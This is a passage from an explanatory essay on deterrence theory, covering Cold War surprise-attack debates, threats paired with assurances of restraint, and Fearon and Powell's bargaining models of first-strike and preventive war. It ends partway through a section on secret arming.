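# Deterrence and First-Strike Incentives Under Mutual Threat of Surprise Attack

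## Deterrence, surprise attack and sanctions: the basic ideas

Deterrence theory is about how states use threats to keep one another from attacking. Its most dangerous case is a pair of rivals that can each strike without warning. Suppose two states, A and B, each have missiles that could wreck the other's airfields, power stations and command posts within half an hour. A has also cut B off from much of its foreign trade. A's banks may not lend to B's, A's firms may not sell B the machine tools and computer chips that B's industry needs, and A presses its allies to apply the same rules. B's economy falls a little further behind each year, but its missiles remain as dangerous as before. B can attack, give way or wait, and its choice depends on what it expects A to do in each case. A likewise has to guess what B will do.

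### The terms

To deter an opponent is to persuade it not to act by threatening to punish it if it does. In the 1950s the United States relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional Soviet attack with thermonuclear weapons, as Wilson (2019) recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of Cold War strategic thought. No attack came, either because the threat worked or because the Soviet leaders never meant to attack, and an outside observer cannot easily tell which.

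Compellence, a term coined by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the use of threats or continuing pressure to make an opponent do something or undo something it has done. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) connects the idea with the American bombing of North Vietnam. The Johnson administration escalated the bombing gradually, hoping to make North Vietnam's leaders stop supporting the Viet Cong insurgency rather than to defeat their armies. An opponent can satisfy a deterrent threat by not acting, but a compellent threat requires it to act, often in public, and the pressure continues until it does.

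A state may strike first out of either of two fears. It makes a preemptive attack because it believes that the enemy is about to attack. In April 1958, according to Wilson, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that American bombers might take off on a false alarm and that Soviet leaders, unsure whether the flights meant a real attack, might launch their own weapons at once. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to worsen, though no enemy attack is imminent. In November 1957 the Gaither Panel, a group of advisers to President Eisenhower, gave him the kind of forecast that could tempt a government to make such an attack. According to historians in the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the panel told him that America's position relative to the Soviet Union would be at its strongest over the next two to three years, and that within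 twelve to twenty years each country would be able to annihilate the other. Eisenhower took this as a reason to examine his bombers' defences rather than to strike while America was ahead.

Second-strike capability is the ability to survive a surprise attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Destructive weapons alone do not provide it. Schelling (1980) illustrates this with the revolver of the Old West in *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* and the chapter that follows it in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first. If both men had been certain of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would have gained by drawing early.

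The same point holds for nuclear forces, as Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, argued with a numerical example in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter disagreed. He wrote that even if the ten bombers were spread over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand anything except a hit that put them inside the bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. On his figures, the ten bombers would provide no second-strike capability, and an enemy who knew this would have little to fear from them.

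Sanctions are economic penalties that one or more states impose on another, such as embargoes, asset freezes and export controls. From the late 1940s, for example, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. A sanctioned state is one subject to such penalties.

### What sanctions are for

Governments use sanctions for several purposes. Suppose B has seized a border province and A responds by banning the sale of machine tools to B. A may want to compel B to give the province back. It may want to contain B by limiting how many missiles B's factories can make, whether or not B returns the province. It may want to punish the seizure without much hope of reversing it. Or it may want to signal to its allies, its voters and other governments that covet their neighbours' land that it objects strongly enough to give up some of its own trade.

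One ban can serve all of these aims, and ministers in the same cabinet may vote for it for different reasons. If A wants the province back, B can get relief from the ban by leaving, but if A wants to weaken B, leaving won't help, because the damage to B's industry is itself the aim. B cannot tell which aim A has from the wording of the ban, and A's government may not have settled on one.

Sanctions can also be used either to deter or to compel. A is trying to deter B when it threatens the ban to keep B's troops out of the province. Once the troops are in the province and the ban is in force, A can use it to compel.

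### How surprise attack became a subject of theory

American officials began to treat surprise as the decisive element of a future world war only in the mid-1950s. They had in mind Pearl Harbor, the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941. Wilson quotes Eisenhower telling a press conference in early 1954 to multiply the effect of Pearl Harbor, which he called a defeat for the United States because it was a surprise. Gavin thinks the period's strategists remembered the attack too simply, as a bolt from the blue, when it had followed American demands on Japan that both governments knew made war very likely.

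The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), a panel of American officials and scientists, said that new weapons had made surprise attack a major problem. Thermonuclear bombs now existed in large numbers, and jet aircraft and ballistic missiles could carry them across the world with little warning.

One of the two remedies Washington tried was inspection. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side would let the other watch its forces from the air. Schelling thought the plan was unusual because each side would reveal information about its own forces. A state that does not intend to attack by surprise benefits if its enemy can see this, since an enemy left guessing may strike out of fear.

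The other remedy was speed. In a RAND report of September 1956, Wohlstetter recommended shelter, dispersal and, above all, a quick take-off for the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. By October 1957 its commander, General Thomas Power, was keeping as many as a third of the bombers on fifteen-minute alert. This made the force harder to destroy on the ground, but it also meant that a false warning could send bombers into the air. Wohlstetter's answer was a procedure called "fail-safe", in which the bombers would fly to a set point and go on to their targets only if they received a special order there. This did not reassure Soviet officials. In April 1958 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had taken off after radar operators mistook meteorites and birds for an attack. He said that if Soviet bombers had taken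 off at the same time, the two fleets would have met over the Arctic and each would have taken the other as proof that war had begun.

In July 1958 the Soviet government agreed to a conference of experts on surprise attack, to meet in Geneva that autumn. The American working group, led by the chemist George Kistiakowsky, reported in August that observation alone would give very little protection against a massive attack, especially one with missiles. The group now thought an agreement on forces should aim chiefly to make a surprise attack unrewarding, rather than to give longer warning. They argued that this would require both sides to limit their forces and the United States to protect its own means of retaliation.

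The conference achieved little. Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries attended, according to a Soviet broadcast that the CIA (1958) recorded. Moscow wanted to tie any safeguards to steps toward disarmament, while the Western delegations had come to discuss inspection. N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*, filed on 18 December, reports that the talks broke up that day with no date to resume, after being deadlocked over their agenda since 10 November. The State Department's historians date the formal suspension to 21 January 1959. Vassily Kuznetsov, the chief Soviet delegate, complained to reporters that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to collect military information.

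Kistiakowsky had come to much the same worry while working in favour of inspection. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he admits that he was growing privately alarmed by inspection even as his delegation was presenting papers in support of it. Inspectors would learn where the American striking forces were, how ready they were and how well the Air Force had protected them. If the system then failed to give warning of an attack, the Soviet Union would have gained a large advantage. Openness that can calm a nervous rival can also show a rival planning an attack where to strike.

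The theory was developed in the same months. Schelling (1958) wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the first of his two papers, in London between February and April of that year, while on leave from Yale. In it he asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could raise the danger of a war that neither wanted. RAND, which was supplying background papers and some of the staff for the American delegation, then gave Wohlstetter an opportunity to sum up years of work on vulnerable air bases. RAND printed "The Delicate Balance of Terror" at the end of 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version in early 1959. Wohlstetter argued that two nuclear powers deter each other only if each can strike back after the worst attack the other can devise, contrary to the comfortable belief that they deter each other automatically. He thought that the United States might not meet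 this condition at some points in the 1960s.

Both men soon called their goal "stability", meaning a deterrent relationship that survives alarms, accidents and crises. Strategists usually credit the idea to game theory, the mathematics of choice among rivals who each try to anticipate the others. Wilson traces it to macroeconomics. Schelling had trained in the 1940s as a follower of John Maynard Keynes. He built models of the national economy in which income and spending keep adjusting to each other, and checked whether a disturbance would die away or feed on itself. In 1958 he modelled two states' chances of attacking by mistake in the same way, and applied the same test in nearly the same words. Wilson's evidence is Schelling's education and the similarity of the methods. Schelling, whom Wilson interviewed before his death in 2016, never saw a connection.

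On Wilson's account, stability first meant that a shock would die out, and had nothing to do with protected missiles. The two ideas came together later in 1958. In September Wohlstetter pencilled the phrase "stable equilibrium" into his draft, and by December Schelling, now at RAND and learning from him, was writing that a balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. The working group's report complicates this timetable a little, because its members had already written in August that stability, which they defined as freedom from the threat of surprise attack, depended "very heavily" on how vulnerable one's own retaliatory forces were. Gavin notes that historians still disagree about who had the idea first.

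### The puzzle of costly war

Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that he believed the Soviet Union already had working long-range missiles. Eisenhower accepted that this was possible but argued that the Russians would still be open to destruction after firing them. He granted that missiles could wreck much of the United States, but said that such an attack "does not make sense for war" because of the retaliation that would follow. He added that it would be at least a few years before the Soviet Union could have enough missiles to stop fearing retaliation.

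His reasoning applies well beyond nuclear weapons. Suppose, for example, that the border province is worth 100 to A and 100 to B. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 20 from the fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war. Any division that gives A more than 30 and less than 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 100 to each of them. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, A prefers any share above 100*p* − *c*A to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than 100*p* + *c*B. The width of the range is *c*A + *c*B, the total cost of the war. A range therefore exists whenever war has a cost, and more destructive weapons widen it. If retaliation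 would cost each side 1,000, even a state that gave up the whole province would do better than it could expect to do by fighting.

Sanctions do not explain why either state would attack when a settlement is available. They reduce what B gets from peace, but A can lift them, so they are one more thing to bargain over. B could concede part of the province in return for restored trade, and both would avoid a war. This reasoning assumes that the province can be divided, that both governments judge the odds of winning alike, that those odds are the same whoever strikes first, and that each will keep its side of the deal.

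## Why threats need a credible promise of restraint

A state gains little from a settlement, even one that both sides prefer to war, if it expects its rival to break it. Likewise, it gains little by giving in to a threat if it expects to be attacked anyway. Suppose A demands that B dismantle a missile base near their border and threatens to bomb the base and the nearby airfields if B refuses. The threat has four parts: the demand, the punishment for refusing, B's belief that A will carry out the threat, and B's belief that A will hold back if B complies. A's promise to hold back, whether stated or implied, is called the assurance.

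Schelling used the example of a man holding a gun to show why a threat needs an assurance (*Arms and Influence*, 1966, quoted in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021). "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the man also implies that he won't shoot if the other person stops. If he means to shoot either way, the other person has no reason to stop.

### When a target complies

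B complies if it expects complying to cost less than defying. Let *L* be what B loses by dismantling the base, *P* the damage the bombing would do, *d* the chance that A bombs after B defies, and *e* the chance that A bombs even after B complies. Defying then costs B *dP* on average and complying costs *L* + *eP*, so B complies if

*L* + *eP* < *dP*, or equivalently (*d* − *e*)*P* > *L*.

Suppose *L* is 20, *P* is 100 and *d* is 0.6, so B expects to lose 60 by defying. If *e* is 0.1, B expects to lose 20 + 10 = 30 by complying, so it complies. If *e* is 0.5, B expects to lose 20 + 50 = 70 by complying, so it defies, even though A's threat is as severe and as credible as before. B switches from complying to defying when *e* rises above 0.4.

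The second form of the condition shows that B's choice depends on the gap between the two probabilities. Suppose A moves more bombers to the border. This raises *d* to 0.9, but B also takes the build-up as a sign that A wants war in any case, so *e* rises to 0.75. The gap is now only 0.15, which multiplied by 100 gives 15. That is less than the 20 B would lose by complying, so B stops complying even though A's threat has become more credible.

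A heavier punishment can sometimes make up for a weak assurance. With *d* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.5, B complies once *P* is above 200. But if B thinks A is equally likely to bomb whether or not B complies, no punishment is large enough. Pauly (2025) makes the same argument in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of efforts to stop states from getting nuclear weapons, and calls compliance a "concession gamble". A target will accept a greater risk of being punished despite complying when the threatened punishment is worse, but a target that is sure of punishment has no reason to concede. The target must also include in *L* any losses it expects from further demands.

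### Why compellence is usually harder than deterrence

The same condition applies to deterrence, but there it is usually easier for the side making the threat to meet. If A only wants B to stay out of a province, A is already leaving B alone, and B can see that staying out has kept it safe so far. In compellence, A may already be hurting B, and B has to trust A to stop.

Compellence also requires the coercer to make the first move. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online review, quotes Schelling's example of two cars. If a driver parks across a road, the other driver must decide whether to collide. But a driver who threatens to ram a car blocking his way has to make a collision unavoidable unless that car moves, which is harder to do and harder to believe.

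A deterrent threat can stand for years, but a target can put off meeting a demand that has no deadline. Schelling and several later theorists therefore held that a compellent threat needs one. According to Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, leaders rarely set deadlines in practice, because they want to keep their options open.

Complying in public can also be humiliating, since everyone can see why B is dismantling the base. Sechser also cites psychological work suggesting that people resist giving up what they have more than they resist forgoing a gain. Another argument he cites, from the political scientist Barry Posen, is that giving in to a compellent threat invites more demands, while giving in to a deterrent threat does not.

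To see how often compellent threats work, Sechser compiled 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and backed the demand with a threat of military force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Pauly cites counts for American threats alone that put the success rate at 18, 29 or 31%, depending on the method. The breakdown of Sechser's cases is more surprising than the total:

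| The state making the threat | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made none | 48 | 12.5% |

These figures cannot show that compellence is harder than deterrence, because the dataset contains no deterrent threats. Comparing the two would be hard anyway, since governments leave some of the most important deterrent threats unspoken. The dataset also omits implicit demands and threats of sanctions alone, and it includes threats from states that may have wanted a refusal as a pretext for war. States also choose when to threaten. Powerful states may make larger demands, or may need explicit threats only against the most stubborn opponents, and either would lower their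 success rate.

Still, a lack of military means cannot explain the poor record of strong states. Sechser has argued elsewhere that a weak state facing a strong one resists to look tough and discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues argue more simply that the weak state expects later demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by giving in. The table is consistent with both explanations.

### Threats that leave something to chance

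Between nuclear powers the weak point is often *d*. B may doubt that A would start a nuclear war over a missile base when B's retaliation would destroy A as well. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A can put bombers on alert or send warships close to B's, which creates some chance that a false alarm or a local commander's mistake will start a war that neither government ordered. B can believe this threat because A only has to be willing to run a risk, not to start a war deliberately. Strategists call this tactic brinkmanship.

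The political scientist Robert Powell turned the idea into a formal game in the 1980s. Two states take turns, and at each turn a state can either back down or raise the risk of a disaster that would hit both. A state's resolve is the largest risk it will run rather than back down.

Suppose B would lose 20 by giving up the base, A would lose 40 by dropping its demand, and each would lose 200 in a nuclear war. B will then accept up to a 10% risk of war (20/200) to keep the base, and A will accept up to 20% (40/200) to get rid of it. If both know these figures, B gives way at once and neither runs any risk. If B is unsure of A's limit, it may hold out while the risk climbs to 5 or 8%, hoping that A will back down first. The danger in Powell's game comes from each side's uncertainty about the other's resolve, and the more resolved state does not always win.

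In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare (2018) objects that Schelling used two ideas of rationality inconsistently. Schelling's leaders calculate their own advantage, but they sometimes pursue it by pretending to be incapable of calculating. The objection has less force against Powell's version, in which both states calculate throughout and the danger comes from chance.

Giving up some control also weakens the coercer's assurance, which is a greater problem. Pauly gives the example of Rotterdam in 1940. The German commander outside the city threatened to bomb it and ordered preparations for the raid to make the threat more credible. Rotterdam surrendered, but his order to hold off reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of bombs anyway. In terms of the condition, his preparations had raised both *d* and *e*.

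### Why strong states have trouble promising restraint

If A can strike by surprise, its promise of restraint is especially hard to make credible. The missiles that make A's threat believable will still work after B complies, and B would have almost no warning of an attack. In a passage quoted in the online review, Schelling wrote that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy them if they comply. He added that too great a capacity for surprise might lead the enemy to strike first rather than lose its weapons. Complying may even increase B's danger, since A has less to fear from attacking once the missile base is gone. B cannot infer A's intentions from its preparations, because troops massing on a border look much the same whether their government wants a concession or an invasion.

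Cebul and colleagues argue that power always makes a state's threats more believable, because the state would probably win a war, but makes its assurances less believable, because it could profitably threaten again. They tested the argument in March 2018 with a survey experiment on 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to harass American forces in the region if the United States refuses.

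The researchers randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also read either that China had kept its 2020 territorial deal with Vietnam or that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. They then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to contest the American presence if the United States refused and if it gave in.

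China's superior power raised the credibility of its threat by about 0.4 points and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.34 points, left that of the threat almost unchanged, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. On balance, superior power also made respondents less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance.

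The experiment supports the claim that power weakens assurances, but it does not show that power makes coercion fail. The median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so added power could still make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when everyone already believes a state's threats, added power could weaken its assurances more than it strengthens its threats, though they did not test this. Their respondents were also members of the public judging a threat of harassment at sea, and leaders who fear losing their missile force might judge a threat differently.

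Pauly looks for this effect in government decisions. He describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more credible make its promise of restraint less credible. He argues that governments neglect this promise. American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

Even a coercer acting in good faith may give its target reason to expect punishment after a concession. It may have tied several demands to one punishment, so that conceding on one brings no relief. It may have allies who want more than it does, or the concession may reveal something that prompts new threats. A coercer may also choose to punish a target that has conceded. In 1975 Henry Kissinger urged "ferocious" air strikes on Cambodia over the seizure of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, even after the release of its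 crew, as a warning to others. Economic pressure adds another difficulty, because a coercer has to act to lift sanctions but can keep a promise not to bomb by doing nothing.

Libya is Pauly's clearest case. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 gave Muammar Qaddafi good reason to take American threats seriously, but it also made him more afraid that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. He asked for assurances. The two governments shared intelligence with him that showed how much they already knew about his nuclear programme, so he could see that a confession would give them no new grounds for attack. He gave the programme up that year. In 2011 American and British air power helped rebels overthrow him.

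In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States also paired a threat with a promise of restraint. It threatened to invade Cuba, pledged not to invade if the Soviet missiles left, and secretly offered to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Pauly cites research in Russian archives which found that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept the pledge without the offer on Turkey. He acknowledges that only a minority of scholars think the pledge alone would have been enough.

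Iran is a harder case for Pauly's theory. It scaled back its weapons programme in 2003 under severe American threats, though nobody had tried to assure it. Pauly points out that the concession was partial and that a severe enough threat can offset a weak assurance. The compliance condition allows for this, but that makes the theory harder to refute, because any concession made without an assurance can be attributed to the severity of the threat.

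Overall, Pauly finds that 15 of 21 attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programmes won concessions, a much better record than in Sechser's data. But Pauly counts partial and temporary concessions, while Sechser counts only full compliance. The 15 also include South Africa from 1989, though Pauly himself attributes its disarmament to the white government's wish not to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government.

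Kydd and McManus give assurances a narrower role in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. In their formal model, threats are useful in most disputes because they win a better share of the bargaining range, while assurances are needed only when war would break out without them. This is compatible with the compliance condition, because B always has some estimate of *e*, and A needs to lower it only when it is too high.

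Even a believable promise of restraint is not always enough. In the model in *Optimal Compellence* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023), a leader never gives in to a coercer he knows to be hostile, because complying would leave his country exposed. But he may also refuse a coercer he knows to be benevolent, if the weapons in dispute bring him personal prestige or help him control his own population.

### What can make restraint believable

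Even a strong state can make its promise more credible, for example by building a record of keeping such promises. Schelling thought a coercer that had forced an opponent to retreat one mile would find it hard to prove it would not demand a second, unless it had a long history of keeping its word. Cebul and colleagues point to Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and later bound Germany by treaties, which helped to delay an alliance between France and Russia. His successors did not maintain this reputation for restraint. A bad record does not always prevent an agreement, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, only four years after Qaddafi's fall.

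Third parties can help if they make A worse off for attacking a target that has complied. But an outside power that would restrain A in every case lowers *d* as well as *e*, and may encourage defiance. Cebul and colleagues cite some evidence that Saddam Hussein expected other powers to restrain the United States. B's own surviving forces similarly protect it whether or not it complies.

Domestic politics can hold a leader to a public promise of restraint. Kydd and McManus's model depends on leaders suffering politically at home when they break an assurance. Cebul and colleagues doubt that this penalty is large enough to rely on, although they cite evidence that voters punish leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. Voters can also replace the leader who made the promise with someone who opposed it. For example, the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement with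 Iran in 2018, under a president who had campaigned against it.

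## When attacking first pays: first-strike advantage and shifting power

A government may also break a promise of restraint because attacking has become advantageous, even if the leaders who made the promise are still in office. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) attributed some wars to the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the temptation to strike first and the fear of future weakness undermine settlements in this same way.

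### The basic model

Powell's version of the bargaining range treats the losses from war as a fraction *d* of the prize. If the whole border province is worth 1 and A would win all of it in a war with probability *p*, then A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Both sides prefer a settlement when A's share *x* lies between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*, a range of width *d*. For example, if *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

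The range exists however lopsided the odds are. Suppose A holds only a tenth of the province but would win a war with probability 0.9. A can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so B has to hand over 0.62 of the province to satisfy it. That leaves B with 0.28. If B fought instead, it could expect 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. B is again better off by 0.2 if it gives way, because it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

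Fearon allowed one exception in principle, a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. He thought such prizes were rare, since states can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that states could strike a deal even over an indivisible prize. If A and B drew lots that gave A the province with probability *p*, each would have the same chance of getting it as in a war, and the province would be undamaged. But the loser of the draw might then fight anyway.

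### A first-strike advantage

Now suppose that the side that strikes first gains an edge. A wins with probability *p* + *f* if it attacks and *p* − *f* if B attacks, so the first-strike advantage is 2*f*. A holds back only if

*x* > (*p* + *f*)(1 − *d*).

B wins with probability 1 − *p* + *f* if it attacks, so it holds back only if 1 − *x* > (1 − *p* + *f*)(1 − *d*), or equivalently

*x* < (*p* − *f*)(1 − *d*) + *d*.

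Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the range a width of *d* − 2*f*(1 − *d*), so no division of the province deters both sides once 2*f*(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*.

With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, raising *f* to 0.1 shrinks the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52. The range closes when *f* reaches 0.125. When *f* is 0.2, A holds back only if it gets more than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and B only if A gets less than 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.44, so no split satisfies both.

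Both sides would still rather have peace than war. An equal division gives each of them 0.5. If they attacked at the same moment, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.4. But a side that strikes first can expect 0.56, leaving its victim with 0.24. Each would gladly promise not to attack if the promise could be enforced, but without enforcement neither can trust the other. Expecting to deal with each other again often makes cooperation possible, but it may not help here because the victim of a surprise attack may be unable to punish the attacker.

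Since a probability can't exceed 1 or fall below 0, 2*f* can't exceed 1. So if war is equally destructive whoever starts it, the range can't close when war would destroy at least half the province. But a surprise attack that destroys the enemy's missiles on the ground improves the attacker's odds and also spares it retaliation, so the range could close even when war would otherwise be that destructive.

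Fearon's version of the model counts each side's costs separately, and the bargaining range closes when the gap between A's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose that gap is 0.8. If retaliation would cost each side ten times the value of the province, the combined costs are 20 and the range is wide open. If a successful first strike by either side would cut the attacker's costs to 0.2 times the value of the province, the combined costs are 0.4 and the range is empty. Second-strike capability prevents this second case because the side that is struck first can still retaliate.

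Fearon found that if attacking first only reduces the attacker's losses from war, without improving its chance of winning, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war narrows but never disappears. New weapons may make both total victory and total defeat more likely, in which case a state that cares most about its survival may find war less attractive.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by eliminating every settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but he found none who reasoned that one side would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. Their countries had been at peace with the same military technology before the crisis. Leaders became concerned about the advantage of striking first only late in the crisis, and to the end they weighed it against political reasons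 for letting the other side start the war.

He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range, leaving less room for error. In the example with no such advantage, A would have to overestimate its chance of winning by 25 percentage points before the range seemed to close. With *f* at 0.1, an overestimate of 5 points would be enough.

### When power is about to shift

The preventive case requires a model that includes future years. Suppose now that the province yields benefits worth 1 every year, which A and B divide anew each year. A would win a war this year with probability *p*, and a war in any later year with probability *p* + Δ. The arithmetic is the same whether B is declining because of A's sanctions or for other reasons. A payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff this year, so a δ close to 1 means that the states are patient.

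If B attacks now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year from then on. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's benefits. From next year A will insist on at least what it could get by fighting, (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), which leaves B with 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) a year. When B is very patient, the single good year hardly matters and B compares the two yearly amounts. It attacks if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), which simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

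With *d* at 0.2, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than 0.25. Suppose A's chance will rise from 0.4 to 0.7. B can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year by attacking now and 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 a year by waiting, so it attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 0.6, waiting gives B 0.52 a year, so it waits.

Patience makes this problem worse. In the first example, if A offers everything this year, B gains an extra 0.52 now but loses 0.04 in every later year. B accepts if δ is below about 0.93 and attacks if it is above.

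Fearon stressed that the declining state in this model attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. He gave the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

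German leaders similarly feared the growth of Russian military power in 1914. Even if Russia had promised not to press its claims in the Balkans hard enough to endanger Austria-Hungary, nobody would have believed that a stronger Russia would keep that promise. Fearon argued that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war. He did not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

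A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger of attack by giving up part of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interpreted this as a way to give the rivals less reason to attack it.

Concessions can also shift power when the disputed thing is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders thought he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked that winter. The missile base in the last section raises the same problem, because giving it up would weaken B's position in its next bargain with A.

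Such disputes need not end in war if each concession shifts the balance only a little. In Fearon's 1996 model, the stronger side makes one small demand after another, and the weaker side always does at least as well by agreeing as by fighting. Powell showed that when war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) in the odds is sure to cause a war. If *d* is 0.2, this threshold is again 0.25. Giving up an island would rarely shift the odds that much, but giving up most of a missile force might.

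### Powell's general condition

Powell's general condition covers all these cases. Let *M*A(*t*) and *M*B(*t*) be the total amounts, counting future years, that A and B could each secure by fighting in year *t*. Let *S* be the total value of all present and future benefits, which is 1/(1 − δ). If A's power is growing, the most it can credibly offer B is the whole of this year's benefits plus whatever will remain after A has taken its own war value next year, or 1 + δ[*S* − *M*A(*t* + 1)]. B fights if it can secure more than that. Rearranged, the condition for war is

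δ*M*A(*t* + 1) − *M*A(*t*) > *S* − [*M*A(*t*) + *M*B(*t*)].

The left side is the increase in what A could get by fighting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what would be left if A and B each received what they could get from war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would together lose by fighting. In the example where A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7, A's war value rises from 0.32 to 0.56 a year, and this increase of 0.24 is larger than the surplus of 0.2.

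First-strike advantages satisfy the same condition, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose *f* is 0.2 and B is deciding whether to strike. If B attacks, A can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from the war. If B makes an offer instead, A can reject it, strike first, and expect 0.56. Holding back therefore shifts power to A by 0.32, again more than the surplus of 0.2, even though neither side's weapons or alliances have changed.

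In general, forgoing a first strike raises the other side's chance of winning by 2*f*. Replacing Δ with 2*f* in the preventive condition gives 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*, the condition for the range to close. A first-strike advantage therefore creates the same problem as a rival's rise, except that the shift lasts only as long as the other side has the first move.

Powell also described how a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence every year indefinitely, even when power is not shifting. Suppose A gets 0.5 of the benefits each year in peace but spends 0.05 on deterring B, leaving 0.45. Suppose also that A would win a war with probability 0.6, that the war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and that A could stop spending on deterrence after winning. A could then expect 0.48 a year from fighting, which is more than it gets in peace.

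In a 1953 letter to Dulles, Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ready indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment it could choose. Powell pointed out that Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but worried about its cost.

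### Arming that the other side cannot see

So far we have assumed that B knows how much stronger A will become. Often a state only suspects that its rival is building new weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They started from the premise that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm rather than from economic growth. If B can see A arming and would attack to stop it, A does better not to arm, and peace holds. But if A can arm in secret, it may hope to finish the weapons before B finds out. B knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone.

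A small change to the preventive condition shows how much suspicion is enough. Let *q* be the chance that A is secretly arming. If A is arming, an attack now spares B a loss of Δ(1 − *d*) a year at a cost of *d*. If A isn't, B pays the cost for nothing. A patient B therefore attacks if

*q*Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

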